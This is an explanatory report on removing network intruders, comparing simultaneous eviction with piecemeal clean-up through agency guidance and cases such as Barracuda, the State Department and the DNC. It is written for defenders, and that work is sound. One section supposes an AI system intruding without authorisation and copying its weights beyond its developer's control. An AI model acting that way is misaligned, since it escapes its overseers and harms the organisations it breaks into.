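# Simultaneous Eviction and Piecemeal Removal of Adaptive Intruders, Human and AI

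## Footholds, and the two ways of removing them

When somebody breaks into an organisation's computers, incident response is the work of finding out what happened, limiting the damage, getting the intruder out and restoring the systems. A foothold is anything that lets the intruder get back in or keep control, such as a malicious program, a stolen password, an account the intruder created or a setting the intruder changed. Intruders often have several. Eviction means removing all of an intruder's access to a network. Defenders can close footholds one at a time as they find them, or wait until they have found as many as possible and close them together. A common rule in incident response is to close them together, on the ground that an intruder who sees one foothold disappear will use another.

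### How one intrusion produces several footholds

Google's guidance on handling security crises describes a hypothetical attack. An engineer receives a well-crafted phishing email and runs a command that downloads a backdoor, a small program that lets the attacker log in to the engineer's workstation remotely. The attacker finds the engineer's credentials for the company's cloud services saved on the machine and uses them to add a key of their own to the list of administrative credentials.

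From then on the attacker hardly needs the workstation and works directly with the cloud services, uploading a machine image and launching dozens of virtual machines in a new cloud project to mine digital currency at the company's expense. The company discovers this last stage of the intrusion first, when an engineer finds an unfamiliar service account (an account used by software rather than a person) in a project nobody recognises.

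By this point the attacker has the backdoor, the engineer's saved credentials, the added key and a set of machines that will run whatever the attacker likes. Reinstalling the workstation would destroy the backdoor, but the key would still work from any computer.

### The kinds of foothold

Two documented campaigns serve as examples. *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), deals with an intruder who added malicious code to several versions of Orion, SolarWinds's network-monitoring product, and in some cases used that code to enter the networks of US government agencies and companies. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with agencies from a dozen other countries,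 describes intruders who have been breaking into telecommunications and other networks since at least 2021.

Malware is the most familiar foothold and, in principle, the simplest to remove, because defenders can delete the program or wipe the machine and reinstall its software. CISA recommends reinstalling any machine the intruder altered, but says this may not be necessary if the intruder only read the machine's data.

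Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because the password still works for its owner, and an intruder who uses it looks like an employee logging in. CISA tells organisations to treat every credential found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system that the matching account later reached as compromised. The passwords it says to reset include those of administrators, service accounts, all ordinary users, the local administrator account on each Windows machine and the accounts that manage network equipment. CISA lists revoking login tokens separately. A token is data showing that a user has already logged in, and it can remain valid after the password has changed.

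An intruder can also create new credentials. The group in the NSA advisory exploited a flaw in network devices to set up administrator accounts for itself, and it may add its own keys to remote-login services that the victim already runs. Resetting employees' passwords doesn't remove these accounts or keys, so defenders have to check who owns every account, key and registered login device.

Many organisations use federated login, in which a central server signs a statement of a user's identity and other services accept it without asking for a password. An intruder who steals the signing key can forge this statement for any user. Changing every user's password would not stop the intruder; the organisation has to replace the key. CISA reports that the SolarWinds intruder got past multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides the password) and moved into Microsoft's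 cloud systems by compromising federated login.

Some footholds are only changed settings. According to NSA, the intruders altered the access lists on routers to let in traffic from their own addresses, opened extra ports for remote access, and built tunnels that blend in with normal traffic. None of this requires a malicious file that a scanner could find. *Cyber Attacks and Remediation*, a guide from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, warns that responders tend to concentrate on workstations and servers, although an intruder may also have got into routers, printers, cameras or industrial controllers, which are less closely monitored.

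Finally, intruders may have resources outside the victim's network. The intruders in the NSA advisory worked from rented servers and compromised routers, and the owners of some of these routers interested them only as a path to other targets. Intruders can also keep tools and copies of stolen keys in a storage account with an outside provider. The victim can block traffic to such places, but needs the provider or a court to get their contents deleted.

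An organisation that removes only the malware has therefore dealt with one of the six kinds of foothold. The eviction phase of CISA's plan for the SolarWinds victims has about a dozen steps, and removing known malware is one of them. The guidance suggests doing it while another step, the reset of a central login secret, is still spreading through the network.

### The stages of response

ANSSI divides the technical work into containment, eviction and eradication, with rebuilding alongside all three. Containment limits what an intruder can do or reach before removal, for instance by blocking internet access at the firewall or disconnecting the backups so that the intruder cannot destroy them. It gives the defenders time, but the agency does not expect it to expel the intruder.

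ANSSI uses "eviction" to mean removing the intruder only from what it calls the trusted core, the part of a system on which the security of everything else depends. The core consists of the directory of users and passwords, the administrators' tools, the security monitoring and the software that runs the virtual machines. Defenders build a clean core out of the intruder's reach and switch over to it abruptly. From there they carry out eradication, the search for whatever the intruder still holds in the rest of the system. On most systems, the agency says, eradication cannot be abrupt, so defenders work sector by sector. The agency therefore gives the two steps different time scales.

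| Stage | What the defenders do | Preparation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Slow the intruder down and protect what matters most | Hours | Days to weeks |
| Eviction | Switch to a clean trusted core | Days to weeks | Hours to days |
| Eradication | Clear the remaining footholds, sector by sector | Weeks | Weeks to months |
| Return to normal | Restore services and tighten security | Months to a year | Months to a year |

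Eviction is the only stage that can take longer to prepare than to carry out.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead sorts the same work into six functions in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), revision 3 of its guide SP 800-61. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The 2012 edition described a cycle of phases, one of which was "containment, eradication and recovery". According to the 2025 revision, that cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

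The new guide defines containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident" and eradication as "mitigating an incident's effects", for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weaknesses that the intruder exploited. It has no separate eviction stage, so disabling accounts falls under eradication while changing passwords falls under recovery. A team that treated these as consecutive stages could delete the malware one week and leave stolen passwords working until the next. The guide does not require this order, since it allows recovery to begin during the response.

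All of this depends on scoping, or finding out which machines, accounts and keys the intruder controls. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the work. They advise searching other likely targets as well as the machines known to be affected, because a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely elsewhere. ANSSI has the remediation team ask the investigators how the attacker communicated with the compromised machines and moved between them, and what the attacker left behind in order to return.

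In the Google case, the team scopes the intrusion by following one trace to the next. The logs show that the engineer's account added the suspicious credentials while the engineer was out of the office, so somebody else must have been using the account. The team then collects the logs of every system the account touched and examines the engineer's laptop and workstation. The workstation leads them to the phishing email and the backdoor, and the cloud logs lead them to the new machines. They also audit the credentials in every existing project, including projects with no sign of trouble, and can verify all of them except the ones they already knew were malicious.

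### Piecemeal remediation and simultaneous eviction

In piecemeal remediation, a team closes footholds one by one as it finds them. In simultaneous eviction, the team cuts off every known foothold within one short, planned period. The strike window is the time between the first cut and the last, and it is never zero because the team needs time to work through the list.

Google's responders choose to remove all the footholds at once. After the alarm at noon, the team investigates through the afternoon and night but leaves the footholds alone. The next day, one person starts listing every affected resource and proposing how to clean up each one. By mid-afternoon the investigators have run out of leads. Once the lawyers and senior managers approve, the team divides up the list and works through it as fast as it can. The engineer gets new credentials, although the phishing email never exposed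 the password, and a freshly installed workstation in case the old one hides a second backdoor. The team also removes the rogue machines and the project that held them.

Suppose the same team had worked piecemeal. At noon it deletes the strange service account. At nine in the evening it discovers the backdoor and reinstalls the workstation. At nine the next morning it learns about the saved credentials and changes them. Each step is correct, and the first comes more than a day earlier than in Google's version, but the strike window is now 21 hours long. For the first nine hours, the attacker still has the backdoor and the engineer's credentials, which are enough to make another key.

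Whether that happens depends on the attacker. An adaptive adversary, one who notices defensive actions and changes behaviour in response, would probably do it. A criminal running the same script against thousands of companies might never look. ANSSI has seen some attackers disappear as soon as the victim detects them, and others stay and adapt to what the defenders do. The team in the example cannot tell at noon which kind it faces. Against the more capable kind, NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations to fully understand what access the intruder has before taking any visible action.

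Large clean-ups usually mix the two approaches. ANSSI's scheme is simultaneous at the trusted core and piecemeal everywhere else, which seems sensible when there are too many machines to reinstall at once. By definition, simultaneous eviction removes only the known footholds, so a foothold that scoping missed survives it, just as it would survive piecemeal removal. ANSSI says defenders can never be certain they have found everything, and tells them to keep watching for the intruder's return.

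### Two kinds of AI adversary

The guidance mostly assumes a human attacker. ANSSI writes that "most attacks are not carried out by autonomous code", so its first question to investigators is about command and control, the channel through which an intruder sends instructions to compromised machines. Defenders who find the channel can watch it and later block it. The agency adds that most autonomous malware also reports back to its controllers in ways that defenders can detect. It is discussing malware in general and does not mention AI.

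An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, so it can carry out many steps by itself. Agents can be involved in an intrusion in two ways, which call for different responses.

A human attacker may choose the victim and the purpose, and have AI agents do some or all of the work the attacker would otherwise do by hand. The footholds are the kinds already described. If the model runs outside the victim's network, its commands must cross a connection that defenders can look for and cut. But the attacker remains at large and can start new agents with any password or key the eviction missed.

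An AI system may also intrude without its developer's authorisation or a human attacker's direction, perhaps after someone started it for a legitimate task. If the developer still controls the computers running the model, it can stop the system at the source, which the victim of a human attacker can rarely do. That advantage depends on where the model weights are. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A copy on a machine outside the developer's control would be a foothold that resetting passwords could not remove.

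The two cases differ in whether a human chose the intrusion. Breaking the developer's rules doesn't distinguish them, because a criminal who uses a commercial model to rob a company breaks those rules too. Some incidents would fall in between, such as when an attacker's agents go on to break into organisations the attacker never named. Responders would then have to remove the agents from places the attacker may not know about, and would still have to deal with the attacker afterwards.

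## How a watching intruder survives piecemeal removal

The main objection to piecemeal remediation is that intruders learn from every foothold the defenders close. Responders call the method "whack-a-mole", and *Remediating Targeted-threat Intrusions* (Aldridge, 2012), a Black Hat security conference paper, explains step by step why it fails. Jim Aldridge worked for Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for their victims and now belongs to Google. The paper covers intruders who choose a particular organisation, intend to stay, and expect defenders to look for them.

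In his account, the victim finds a few infected machines and immediately blocks the internet addresses the malware reports to, resets the passwords it knows the intruders have, and rebuilds the machines. Everyone thinks the problem is solved. The intruders see what stopped working and can tell from that which programs and channels the defenders know about. They come back through a backdoor on a machine nobody has examined and carry on, avoiding those programs and channels. The victim notices nothing more until an outsider, such as the police, reports that the network is compromised.

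Piecemeal removal hurts defenders mostly by alerting the intruders, who can then make what the defenders know out of date. When investigators find a malicious program on one machine, they largely search for others by looking for the same program. Suppose the intruders have ten footholds and the defenders have found four. Removing the four leaves six, whichever method they use. But as long as the intruders suspect nothing, they have little reason to change their programs and addresses, so each discovery helps with the next. Once they know, they can replace the programs on the remaining six machines and add a few more footholds. A search for the old program then finds nothing, just as it would if the intruders were gone. Aldridge writes that some groups prepare for this by giving each piece of malware its own command-and-control addresses, so that finding one doesn't cut off the rest.

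He draws two principles from this. Because any defensive action may provoke a reaction, defenders should do nothing to disrupt the intruders until they are ready to remove them completely. While the investigation runs, defenders should prepare to do this in a single short event. The preparation typically took four to eight weeks and the event a weekend. Before the event, administrators shouldn't change the stolen passwords, block the intruders' addresses or rebuild the infected machines, but they should record more of what happens on the network.

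Aldridge's argument assumes a victim that has never dealt with such intruders, can see little of what happens on its own machines, and has probably had the intruders inside for years. He thinks an organisation should act immediately if it spots a new backdoor within hours and can see where else the intruders have been, or if it is watching thieves move its money. He also thinks the old method suited "automated threats", whereas in a targeted intrusion the real adversary is a person and the malware only a tool. His argument depends on the adversary being adaptive, which in 2012 meant human.

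### What gives the defenders away

A tip-off is a defensive action or message that shows intruders they have been discovered. For example, intruders can notice when a blocked address cuts off their malware, a reset password makes their next login fail, or a machine they were using goes offline. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues on how Google's engineers recover from attacks, describes a hypothetical team that has found six compromised machines but doesn't know how the attacker got in. The team rebuilds all six. The attacker, who is still on a seventh machine, sees them disappear and may decide to destroy everything still within reach.

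One dead machine or failed login is a weak signal, since machines break and passwords expire. Six machines vanishing together are harder to explain.

Intruders who can read the defenders' messages don't have to guess what the team will do next. Perry and colleagues list email, chat, calendars, bug-tracking systems and code changes among the things an attacker can watch. An attacker logged in to the team's chat may even work out things that the team hasn't. Responders therefore set up separate communications before an eviction.

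The best-known group to do this is Scattered Spider, criminals who steal data from large companies and extort money from them. CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with the FBI, reports that the group often searches a victim's chat and email for discussion of the intrusion and the response. Its members also frequently join the victim's response calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and to open new ways in. To do this, they sometimes create new identities inside the company and back them up with fake social media profiles.

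CISA and its partners, who by then included agencies from Canada, Australia and the UK, updated the advisory in July 2025 with findings from FBI investigations as recent as June. The reports of the group joining calls are older. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, CISA warn of Scattered Spider hackers targeting commercial facilities* quoted the same sentences from the first version, including the one about new identities that the update marks as an addition. In that passage, the update adds only that the group hides behind proxy networks and keeps changing its machine names. The agencies don't give a number of calls or victims, so "frequently" is as precise as the public evidence gets. But the description comes from criminal investigations, and the agencies kept it in the update.

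### What the intruders can do next

An intruder's simplest response to piecemeal removal is to go quiet. Fidelis Cybersecurity's *Shutting the Door on the Attacker*, a guide from a company that sells incident response, warns that intruders who notice an expulsion starting may stop all activity and return later through a backdoor nobody found. Defenders then can't easily tell whether the intruders have left or are waiting. In one of the company's cases, a transport firm had seen no sign of its intruders for months, but investigators warned that the intruders might still be there.

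Mandiant described a more deliberate version in September 2025. It recovered a backdoor programmed to wait until a date months ahead before contacting its controllers. The intruders had installed it on one of the victim's internal servers after the victim's investigation had begun. Mandiant concluded that the intruders were watching the response and adapting to it. If so, an investigation can alert intruders even when defenders hold back every disruptive action.

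Intruders can also keep a foothold in reserve. Scattered Spider used to connect its own login provider to the victim's single sign-on system, which let it log in as any user even after passwords had changed. CISA says investigators haven't identified this as a current technique. If a group with such a foothold overhears plans for a password reset, it can let the reset go ahead and still have access.

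The most serious possibility is that intruders will start wrecking systems once they realise they are about to lose them. Fidelis Cybersecurity and Perry and colleagues both warn of this, but neither gives a case in which a tip-off caused it. The fear is reasonable, but there is much less evidence for it than for the other responses. The risk probably depends on what the intruders came for, since spies lose future access by wiping a network, while extortionists may gain from it.

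### Barracuda's email gateways, 2023

Barracuda sells an appliance that screens an organisation's email. From October 2022, a group exploited a flaw in these appliances to get into them and sometimes into the networks behind them. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues investigated the case for Mandiant and attribute the attacks to spies working for China. Their report, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (2023), is the main account of the case.

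| Date in 2023 | Barracuda | The intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Discovers the intrusion | |
| 20–21 May | Patches the flaw, then starts sending out patches meant to remove the intruders | Begin altering their malware (21–22 May) |
| 22–24 May | Announces the flaw publicly (23 May) | Carry out a burst of operations against victims in at least 16 countries |
| 30 May | | Mandiant first sees another backdoor |
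| 6 June | Repeats its advice to isolate and replace compromised appliances | |

The group had been active for seven months when the first clean-up patches came out, and it changed its malware within about a day. Larsen and colleagues read this as a reaction to the patches, and the timing makes coincidence unlikely. Some of the changes were meant to stop the patches from working, and the group also added new ways of staying on the appliances.

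The patch closed the original entry point. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant found no successful use of the flaw after 20 May, although the FBI had called the fixes ineffective. The group remained on some appliances through footholds it had established earlier. According to a statement that Computer Weekly published, about 5% of active appliances had shown known signs of compromise by 8 June, and malware was still running on some despite further patches. Barracuda had based those patches on the signs it already knew, while the intruders were changing those signs.

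The intruders also seem to have planned for attempts to remove them. In a follow-up quoted by TechTarget, Mandiant reported that the group rushed the additional backdoor to selected targets after Barracuda recommended replacing the appliances. Mandiant concluded that the group had "anticipated and was prepared for remediation efforts".

This is strong evidence that intruders react to removal, but weaker evidence that Barracuda should have waited. The intruders were actively using the flaw, and each week of silence would have left it open. With customers around the world, Barracuda could hardly have patched all the appliances or told all their owners without the intruders finding out. Replacing the appliances removed every foothold on them at once, including the unknown ones. It did not remove footholds elsewhere in a victim's network, and Mandiant advised customers to search for those too.

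### The State Department, 2014

In November 2014 the US State Department shut down its unclassified email system for a weekend, ostensibly for maintenance. A former official later said the maintenance was a cover story to keep intruders from learning that the government was about to remove them, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. But ITPro's *Hackers hit US State Department email system*, written at the time, already attributed the shutdown to a break-in.

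NSA staff cut the channel between the intruders and their malware, and the intruders set up another. This went on for about 24 hours. "We would take an action; they would then counter that," said Richard Ledgett, the agency's deputy director, in Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). Unlike an ordinary company, the defenders had help from NSA intelligence staff, who could see the intruders preparing their next moves.

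Some of the details are uncertain. Ledgett first dated the fight to 2015, and an NSA spokesperson corrected the year in Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) but declined to discuss anything else. Ledgett didn't name the country or the department. Unnamed officials identified both and blamed a group working for Russian intelligence.

The accounts also disagree about how it ended. Officials told the Washington Post that NSA prevailed, and Defense One wrote that it succeeded "eventually". But three months after the shutdown, Yadron (2015) reported in the Wall Street Journal that, according to three people familiar with the investigation, the government still hadn't got the intruders out. Each time investigators blocked a tool, the intruders altered it slightly and tried again. The Register's *The US State Department can't kick hackers out of its networks*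 (2015) noted that Bloomberg had reported the same. The 24 hours may have been one episode in a longer fight, or the intruders may have left and returned, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

The altered tools closely match Aldridge's description of whack-a-mole. The weekend matches it less well, because the government had concealed its plan, chosen its moment and spied on its opponents, and, according to newspaper accounts, was still finding intruders in February. No public source gives the number of footholds the defenders knew about when they began. If they had missed several, the case supports better scoping but provides little evidence on whether to close the known footholds together.

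Accounts from Ledgett and Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, also complicate the rule, because both men described the intruders' persistence as new. Mandia said that until about August 2014, this kind of group normally retreated when investigators appeared on a network. A tip-off therefore often made such intruders leave, or at least appear to. But Aldridge was already advising secrecy in 2012, so either his clients faced a different sort of intruder or some of the intruders who seemed to retreat had only gone quiet.

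### How good the evidence is

Aldridge writes that the approach "has proven successful in the field", meaning in Mandiant's own cases, but he gives no count of them and no failure rate. In the slides for his talk, *Targeted Intrusion Remediation*, he says he has removed information to protect clients, which is understandable but leaves an outsider nothing to check. Mandiant's responders are also likely to have seen mostly the failures of piecemeal removal, because a company whose piecemeal clean-up worked has no reason to hire them afterwards.

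Fidelis Cybersecurity comes closest to comparing the two methods directly. It calls them reactive and coordinated expulsion, and considers the coordinated kind generally more effective. It describes two cases of each, and all four ended well.

In the first reactive case, intruders were using a computer services firm as a route into its clients' networks. The responders removed malware as they found it. The intruders tried several times to return, and the responders caught every attempt.

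In the second, messier case, an energy company was already blocking the intruders' addresses when the responders arrived, so secrecy was no longer possible. The responders found malware that stole passwords, so they reset every password in the company. Several weeks later they found a different password-stealing program and had to reset them all again. The intruders also kept some of their abilities because they were using administrators' tools that the company couldn't do without. But they failed when they tried to break back in from outside, and the responders took the attempt as a sign that no hidden backdoors remained. The company said it would choose a coordinated expulsion next time.

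Four cases that a vendor picked for a brochure show that piecemeal removal sometimes succeeds, even against intruders who know about it and fight back. They can't show which method works better, because they were selected for marketing. A simple count of successes would also mislead, since the company recommends acting immediately when intruders are stealing data and waiting when they are not, so the two methods start from different situations. One disadvantage of coordination, according to the company, is a higher risk that intruders will notice the preparations and do damage.

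None of these sources has a comparison group. A useful study would follow similar organisations with similar intruders, record which method each chose before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many were breached again by the same intruders within, say, a year. Incident response companies may together have enough case files to attempt it.

Support for holding back comes instead from agreement among practitioners. Perry and colleagues write that responders generally agree on understanding an attack fully before ejecting the attacker, but they caution readers to apply this with care. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* helps defenders plan an intruder's removal systematically. Packt's *Defensive perspective*, a textbook chapter, teaches removal in one swift response and warns that some organisations use up their security budget on an eviction that fails. This agreement deserves some weight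 because these practitioners have watched evictions go wrong. However, the sources overlap, since Aldridge's paper, the Barracuda investigation and the delayed backdoor all come from Mandiant. It is well documented that intruders watch defenders and adapt. It is sensible to infer from this that holding back produces better evictions, but the effect has not yet been measured.

### Keeping the intruders out

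Frode Hommedal, a Norwegian incident responder, argues that the aim of an eviction is to keep intruders out and that the moment of removal matters less. An organisation that closes every foothold in a single day but leaves the original weakness in place may gain only a few days before they return.

Aldridge makes a similar point in his slides, where he tells his audience to "redefine winning", because such attackers will return, and to aim to make their work harder and find them sooner. In the paper he compares two companies. Intruders get into the first, steal what they want within days or weeks, and plant several kinds of backdoor without anyone noticing. The second company recognises the initial backdoor within hours, checks which other machines are affected, and stops the intruders before they spread. Aldridge calls the second case a win, even though the intruders got in.

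He therefore advises defenders to hold back before the eviction but to contain any sign of intruders immediately once it is over, because the intruders should no longer have hidden footholds to retreat to. He also has organisations change every password during the eviction, partly because returning intruders may try the ones they collected last time.

By this standard, the computer services firm did well. Although it worked piecemeal, it watched closely enough to catch each return. Even given Hommedal's point, the timing of removal still matters, because intruders who still have a working foothold don't need to get back in, and monitoring built to catch new arrivals may miss them.

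## How a simultaneous eviction is carried out

Reinstalling hundreds of machines and changing every password takes days, while an intruder who is watching may react within hours. Defenders therefore disconnect the network from the internet before they start. An intruder who operates from outside can then see that something has happened but can't respond until the network is reconnected.

CISA's May 2021 guidance on the SolarWinds intrusion describes a simultaneous eviction in detail. It is for federal agencies that had used the affected versions of Orion and had found signs that the intruder had moved further into their networks. The guidance divides the work into three phases (pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction), and CISA tells agencies to follow the steps in order.

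### Before the eviction

Defenders first decide which machines the eviction must cover. CISA defines the scope by the trust boundary, the limit within which machines accept one another's credentials. It counts any machine that trusts an affected Orion server, or shares even one account with it, as part of the same network, wherever the machine is located. Agencies therefore have to list the services that issue their logins and everything that accepts those logins.

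They then trace the credentials from machine to machine. Suppose the Orion server stored the password of a backup account, that account could log in to forty file servers, and an administrator of the central directory had left a password on one of them. The intruder may then control the directory, even though Orion held no password for it. If an agency can't show that all such activity is innocent, CISA tells it to assume that the intruder has the most powerful credentials on the Orion server.

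If the intruder has administrators' credentials or has forged federated logins, CISA expects that fixing individual machines and accounts will probably fail. It tells organisations to consider everything inside the trust boundary compromised, and in many cases it regards a full rebuild as the safest course. Replacing everything inside the boundary simplifies part of the scoping, because defenders don't need to have found every foothold there, provided they have drawn the boundary correctly. Barracuda's customers, for example, could replace their appliances without first finding every foothold on them.

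The rest of the preparation is more routine. Administrators check the settings of network equipment, including those each device will load when it next restarts, and record more of what happens on important machines. They also try to keep every computer switched on through the eviction, because a laptop that is off or disconnected won't receive the changes. CISA suggests confining returning laptops to a small, restricted part of the network until somebody has checked them.

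An intruder can see some of this work. Before disconnecting, agencies are supposed to remove unnecessary firewall rules and restrict connections between workstations. Aldridge's advice to disrupt nothing seems to rule this out. By May 2021, however, there was little left to hide, because the US government had publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April and CISA had published the eviction procedure. The procedure depends less on surprise than on leaving the intruder unable to respond. But agencies could still conceal their own eviction dates and lists of the intruder's footholds, and CISA tells them to discuss these only on systems the intruder hasn't compromised.

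### Disconnecting first

Suppose the clean-up will take four days. If the network stays online, the strike window is four days long. If the defenders disconnect the network first, an outside intruder can react only until the last connection closes, so the strike window for that intruder is as long as the disconnection takes.

Intruders can replace a channel that defenders block. In the State Department case, NSA staff cut the intruders' command-and-control channel and the intruders set up another. Disconnecting the network also closes the channels that defenders don't know about, as long as the organisation knows all its own connections. A large organisation may have several internet providers, branch offices with their own lines, and links to suppliers. One forgotten line could leave the intruder a way in throughout the eviction.

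CISA expects the disconnection to last three to five days. It allows a partial disconnection for organisations that can reliably identify every compromised machine and account and take those offline without affecting the rest. That would interrupt the intruder's command and control while much of the organisation kept working. However, it depends entirely on accurate scoping, which stolen credentials make hard.

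### Why the order matters

The eviction phase has eleven steps.

| Step | What the defenders do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Disconnect the network from the internet |
| 2 | Reset the central login secret twice |
| 3 | Delete known malware while the resets spread |
| 4 | Check network equipment and reload its software where possible |
| 5 | Remove suspicious devices registered for multi-factor authentication |
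| 6 | Reinstall altered machines |
| 7 | Regain control of the directory, using separate administrator accounts and dedicated workstations |
| 8 | Change passwords and keys throughout the organisation |
| 9 | Cut the link between the network and its cloud services, and clean up the cloud accounts |
| 10 | Clear stored internet addresses and restart every machine |
| 11 | Check that every step is complete on every machine and account |

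The central login secret in step 2 is the best example of a credential that an intruder can use to create others. In a Windows network, a central server gives users a ticket when they log in, and other machines accept the ticket as proof of identity. The server protects these tickets with the key of an account called krbtgt. Anyone who has copied the key can forge a ticket for any user, including an administrator.

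If defenders change all the other passwords first and leave krbtgt until the end, an intruder with the old krbtgt key and a way into the network can forge an administrator's ticket without any of the new passwords. The intruder can then use the ticket to collect the new credentials from the directory or create another account, and the defenders have to change every password again.

Defenders have to reset krbtgt twice because Windows keeps the previous key as well as the current one, so that tickets issued shortly before a change still work. After the first reset, the stolen key becomes the previous key, so tickets forged with it still work. The second reset removes it. The first reset has to reach every login server before the second begins, which can take a long time on a large network. CISA tells defenders to leave the network equipment alone until both resets finish, since working on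 it could interrupt them.

Even this order wouldn't work on a connected network. The defenders reset krbtgt in step 2 but don't change the administrators' passwords until step 8, so an intruder who could still log in as an administrator could copy the new krbtgt key in between. Reversing the steps wouldn't help, because the intruder could use the old krbtgt key to get the new passwords. Disconnecting the network solves this because an outside intruder can no longer reach it to use either secret.

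The order of the later steps makes sense for similar reasons. Some malware records what people type, so an employee who chooses a new password on an infected machine may reveal it to the intruder. The malware can't send the password while the network is offline, but can store it until the connection returns. Reinstalling machines before changing passwords avoids this, and the dedicated workstations of step 7 give administrators clean machines to work from. In the cloud, CISA tells agencies to secure the administrators' accounts before they revoke existing login tokens. Otherwise an intruder with an administrator's account could log in again and get a new token.

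Computers in a Windows network have their own passwords, which they normally change every 30 days. CISA shortens the interval to two or three days during the eviction so that these passwords also change soon. A machine stays off the network until it has been through all the steps.

### What disconnection doesn't stop

Many organisations keep their email and files with a cloud provider, where anyone with valid credentials can reach them from any computer, even after the organisation disconnects its own network. CISA leaves the cloud accounts until step 9, so an intruder with a stolen signing key could keep reading email there for days after step 1. CISA probably waits because the cloud services accept logins from the organisation's own login server. If defenders cleaned the cloud first, it would still accept logins from a server they hadn't yet cleaned.

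Disconnection also depends on the intruder's decisions coming from outside. A malicious program can carry instructions to delete files on a certain date or when it loses contact with its controllers. An AI agent running on the victim's machines could choose its next step without an outside operator, and could still use stolen credentials on every machine that accepts them. Defenders facing such an intruder would again have the problem of the two secrets.

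Some organisations can't go offline for three to five days. A hospital may need outside connections to treat patients, and a payments company can't operate without them. CISA asks agencies to work out beforehand which critical functions the eviction will interrupt, but that assessment doesn't remove the need for these connections. Defenders can restrict and closely watch a connection that has to stay open, but the intruder may still have a way to react.

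### Reconnecting, and what the eviction costs

Reconnection is the first real test of the eviction, because any foothold the defenders missed can contact its controllers again. Under CISA's guidance, senior leaders decide whether to reconnect, and they should first hear what the team has completed and what risk remains. They may have to wait longer than planned, since the eviction can reveal new evidence and create new tasks.

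Over the next 60 days, the agency tightens control of its administrators' accounts, for example by restricting remote logins to the people who need them and letting extra privileges expire. It also starts monitoring more closely right away, with no fixed end date. CISA asks for extended vigilance because this intruder has shown "extreme patience". CISA also tells agencies to look for failed logins after they change the credentials for network equipment. Many will come from forgotten programs that still use the old password, but one could come from the intruder.

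*Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), CISA's short briefing for leaders, calls full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex" and advises organisations without the necessary experience to hire outside help. Goldstein, in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, also acknowledges that some organisations will find it time-consuming. Neither source estimates the staff or money required. CISA expects the 60 days of work on administrators' accounts to disrupt normal business, in addition to the disruption from the days offline.

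Federal agencies had a deadline of 16 July 2021, about two months after the guidance came out, or 90 days after they discovered further activity by the intruder. All of them had to complete the pre-eviction phase, but only those that found more signs of the intruder had to go on to the eviction.

### The Eviction Strategies Tool

The SolarWinds guidance covers one intruder and one set of products. CISA has since released a more general planning aid, announced on 30 July 2025 in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). Jermaine Roebuck, who led threat hunting at CISA, said organisations had struggled to identify the right steps and put them in the right order. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of intruders' techniques, developed the tool under contract.

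Defenders enter the techniques they have found into Playbook-NG, a web application that returns a list of countermeasures from COUN7ER, a database of more than 100 actions for containing or removing an intruder. According to CISA, each entry explains what the action should achieve, how to prepare for it and do it, what could go wrong, and which other actions have a similar effect. Playbook-NG doesn't keep what defenders enter, so they have to export the plan and store it somewhere safe.

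According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, teams can also start from a template, such as one for ransomware or for a known group like Volt Typhoon. Custom plans automatically include several baseline measures useful in many incidents. When investigators find something new, the team can load the old plan, add the finding and get the matching countermeasures.

This is better than starting from a blank page, especially for a team that has never evicted anyone. It is less clear how much the tool helps with sequencing, which Roebuck named as part of the problem. The guide describes grouping a finished plan by countermeasure or by the technique it addresses. Neither grouping gives the order of the steps, so a team would probably still have to work out for itself that it should reset krbtgt before the passwords. The plan can address only what the investigation found, though the baseline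 measures may happen to remove a foothold that nobody has found.

### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

In June 2016, the security company CrowdStrike carried out a planned eviction of intruders from the systems of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. According to its published account (CrowdStrike, 2020), the company started work on 1 May, spent four to six weeks locating the intruders, and held a "coordinated remediation event" from 10 to 13 June. The team put new infrastructure in place rather than trust the old systems. The schedule is close to the one Aldridge recommended.

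CrowdStrike found two groups on the network and linked both to Russian intelligence. It identified one as the group that had broken into the State Department. Both groups kept returning to change their malware and command-and-control channels.

*United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment by the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, charges twelve Russian military intelligence officers and gives details of the other group. It alleges that the officers first broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports candidates for the House of Representatives. Their malware allegedly recorded the keystrokes of a DCCC employee who was also allowed to log in to the DNC network, and they used the stolen credentials to reach about 33 DNC computers. The trust boundary therefore ran around both committees, even though they were separate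 party organisations.

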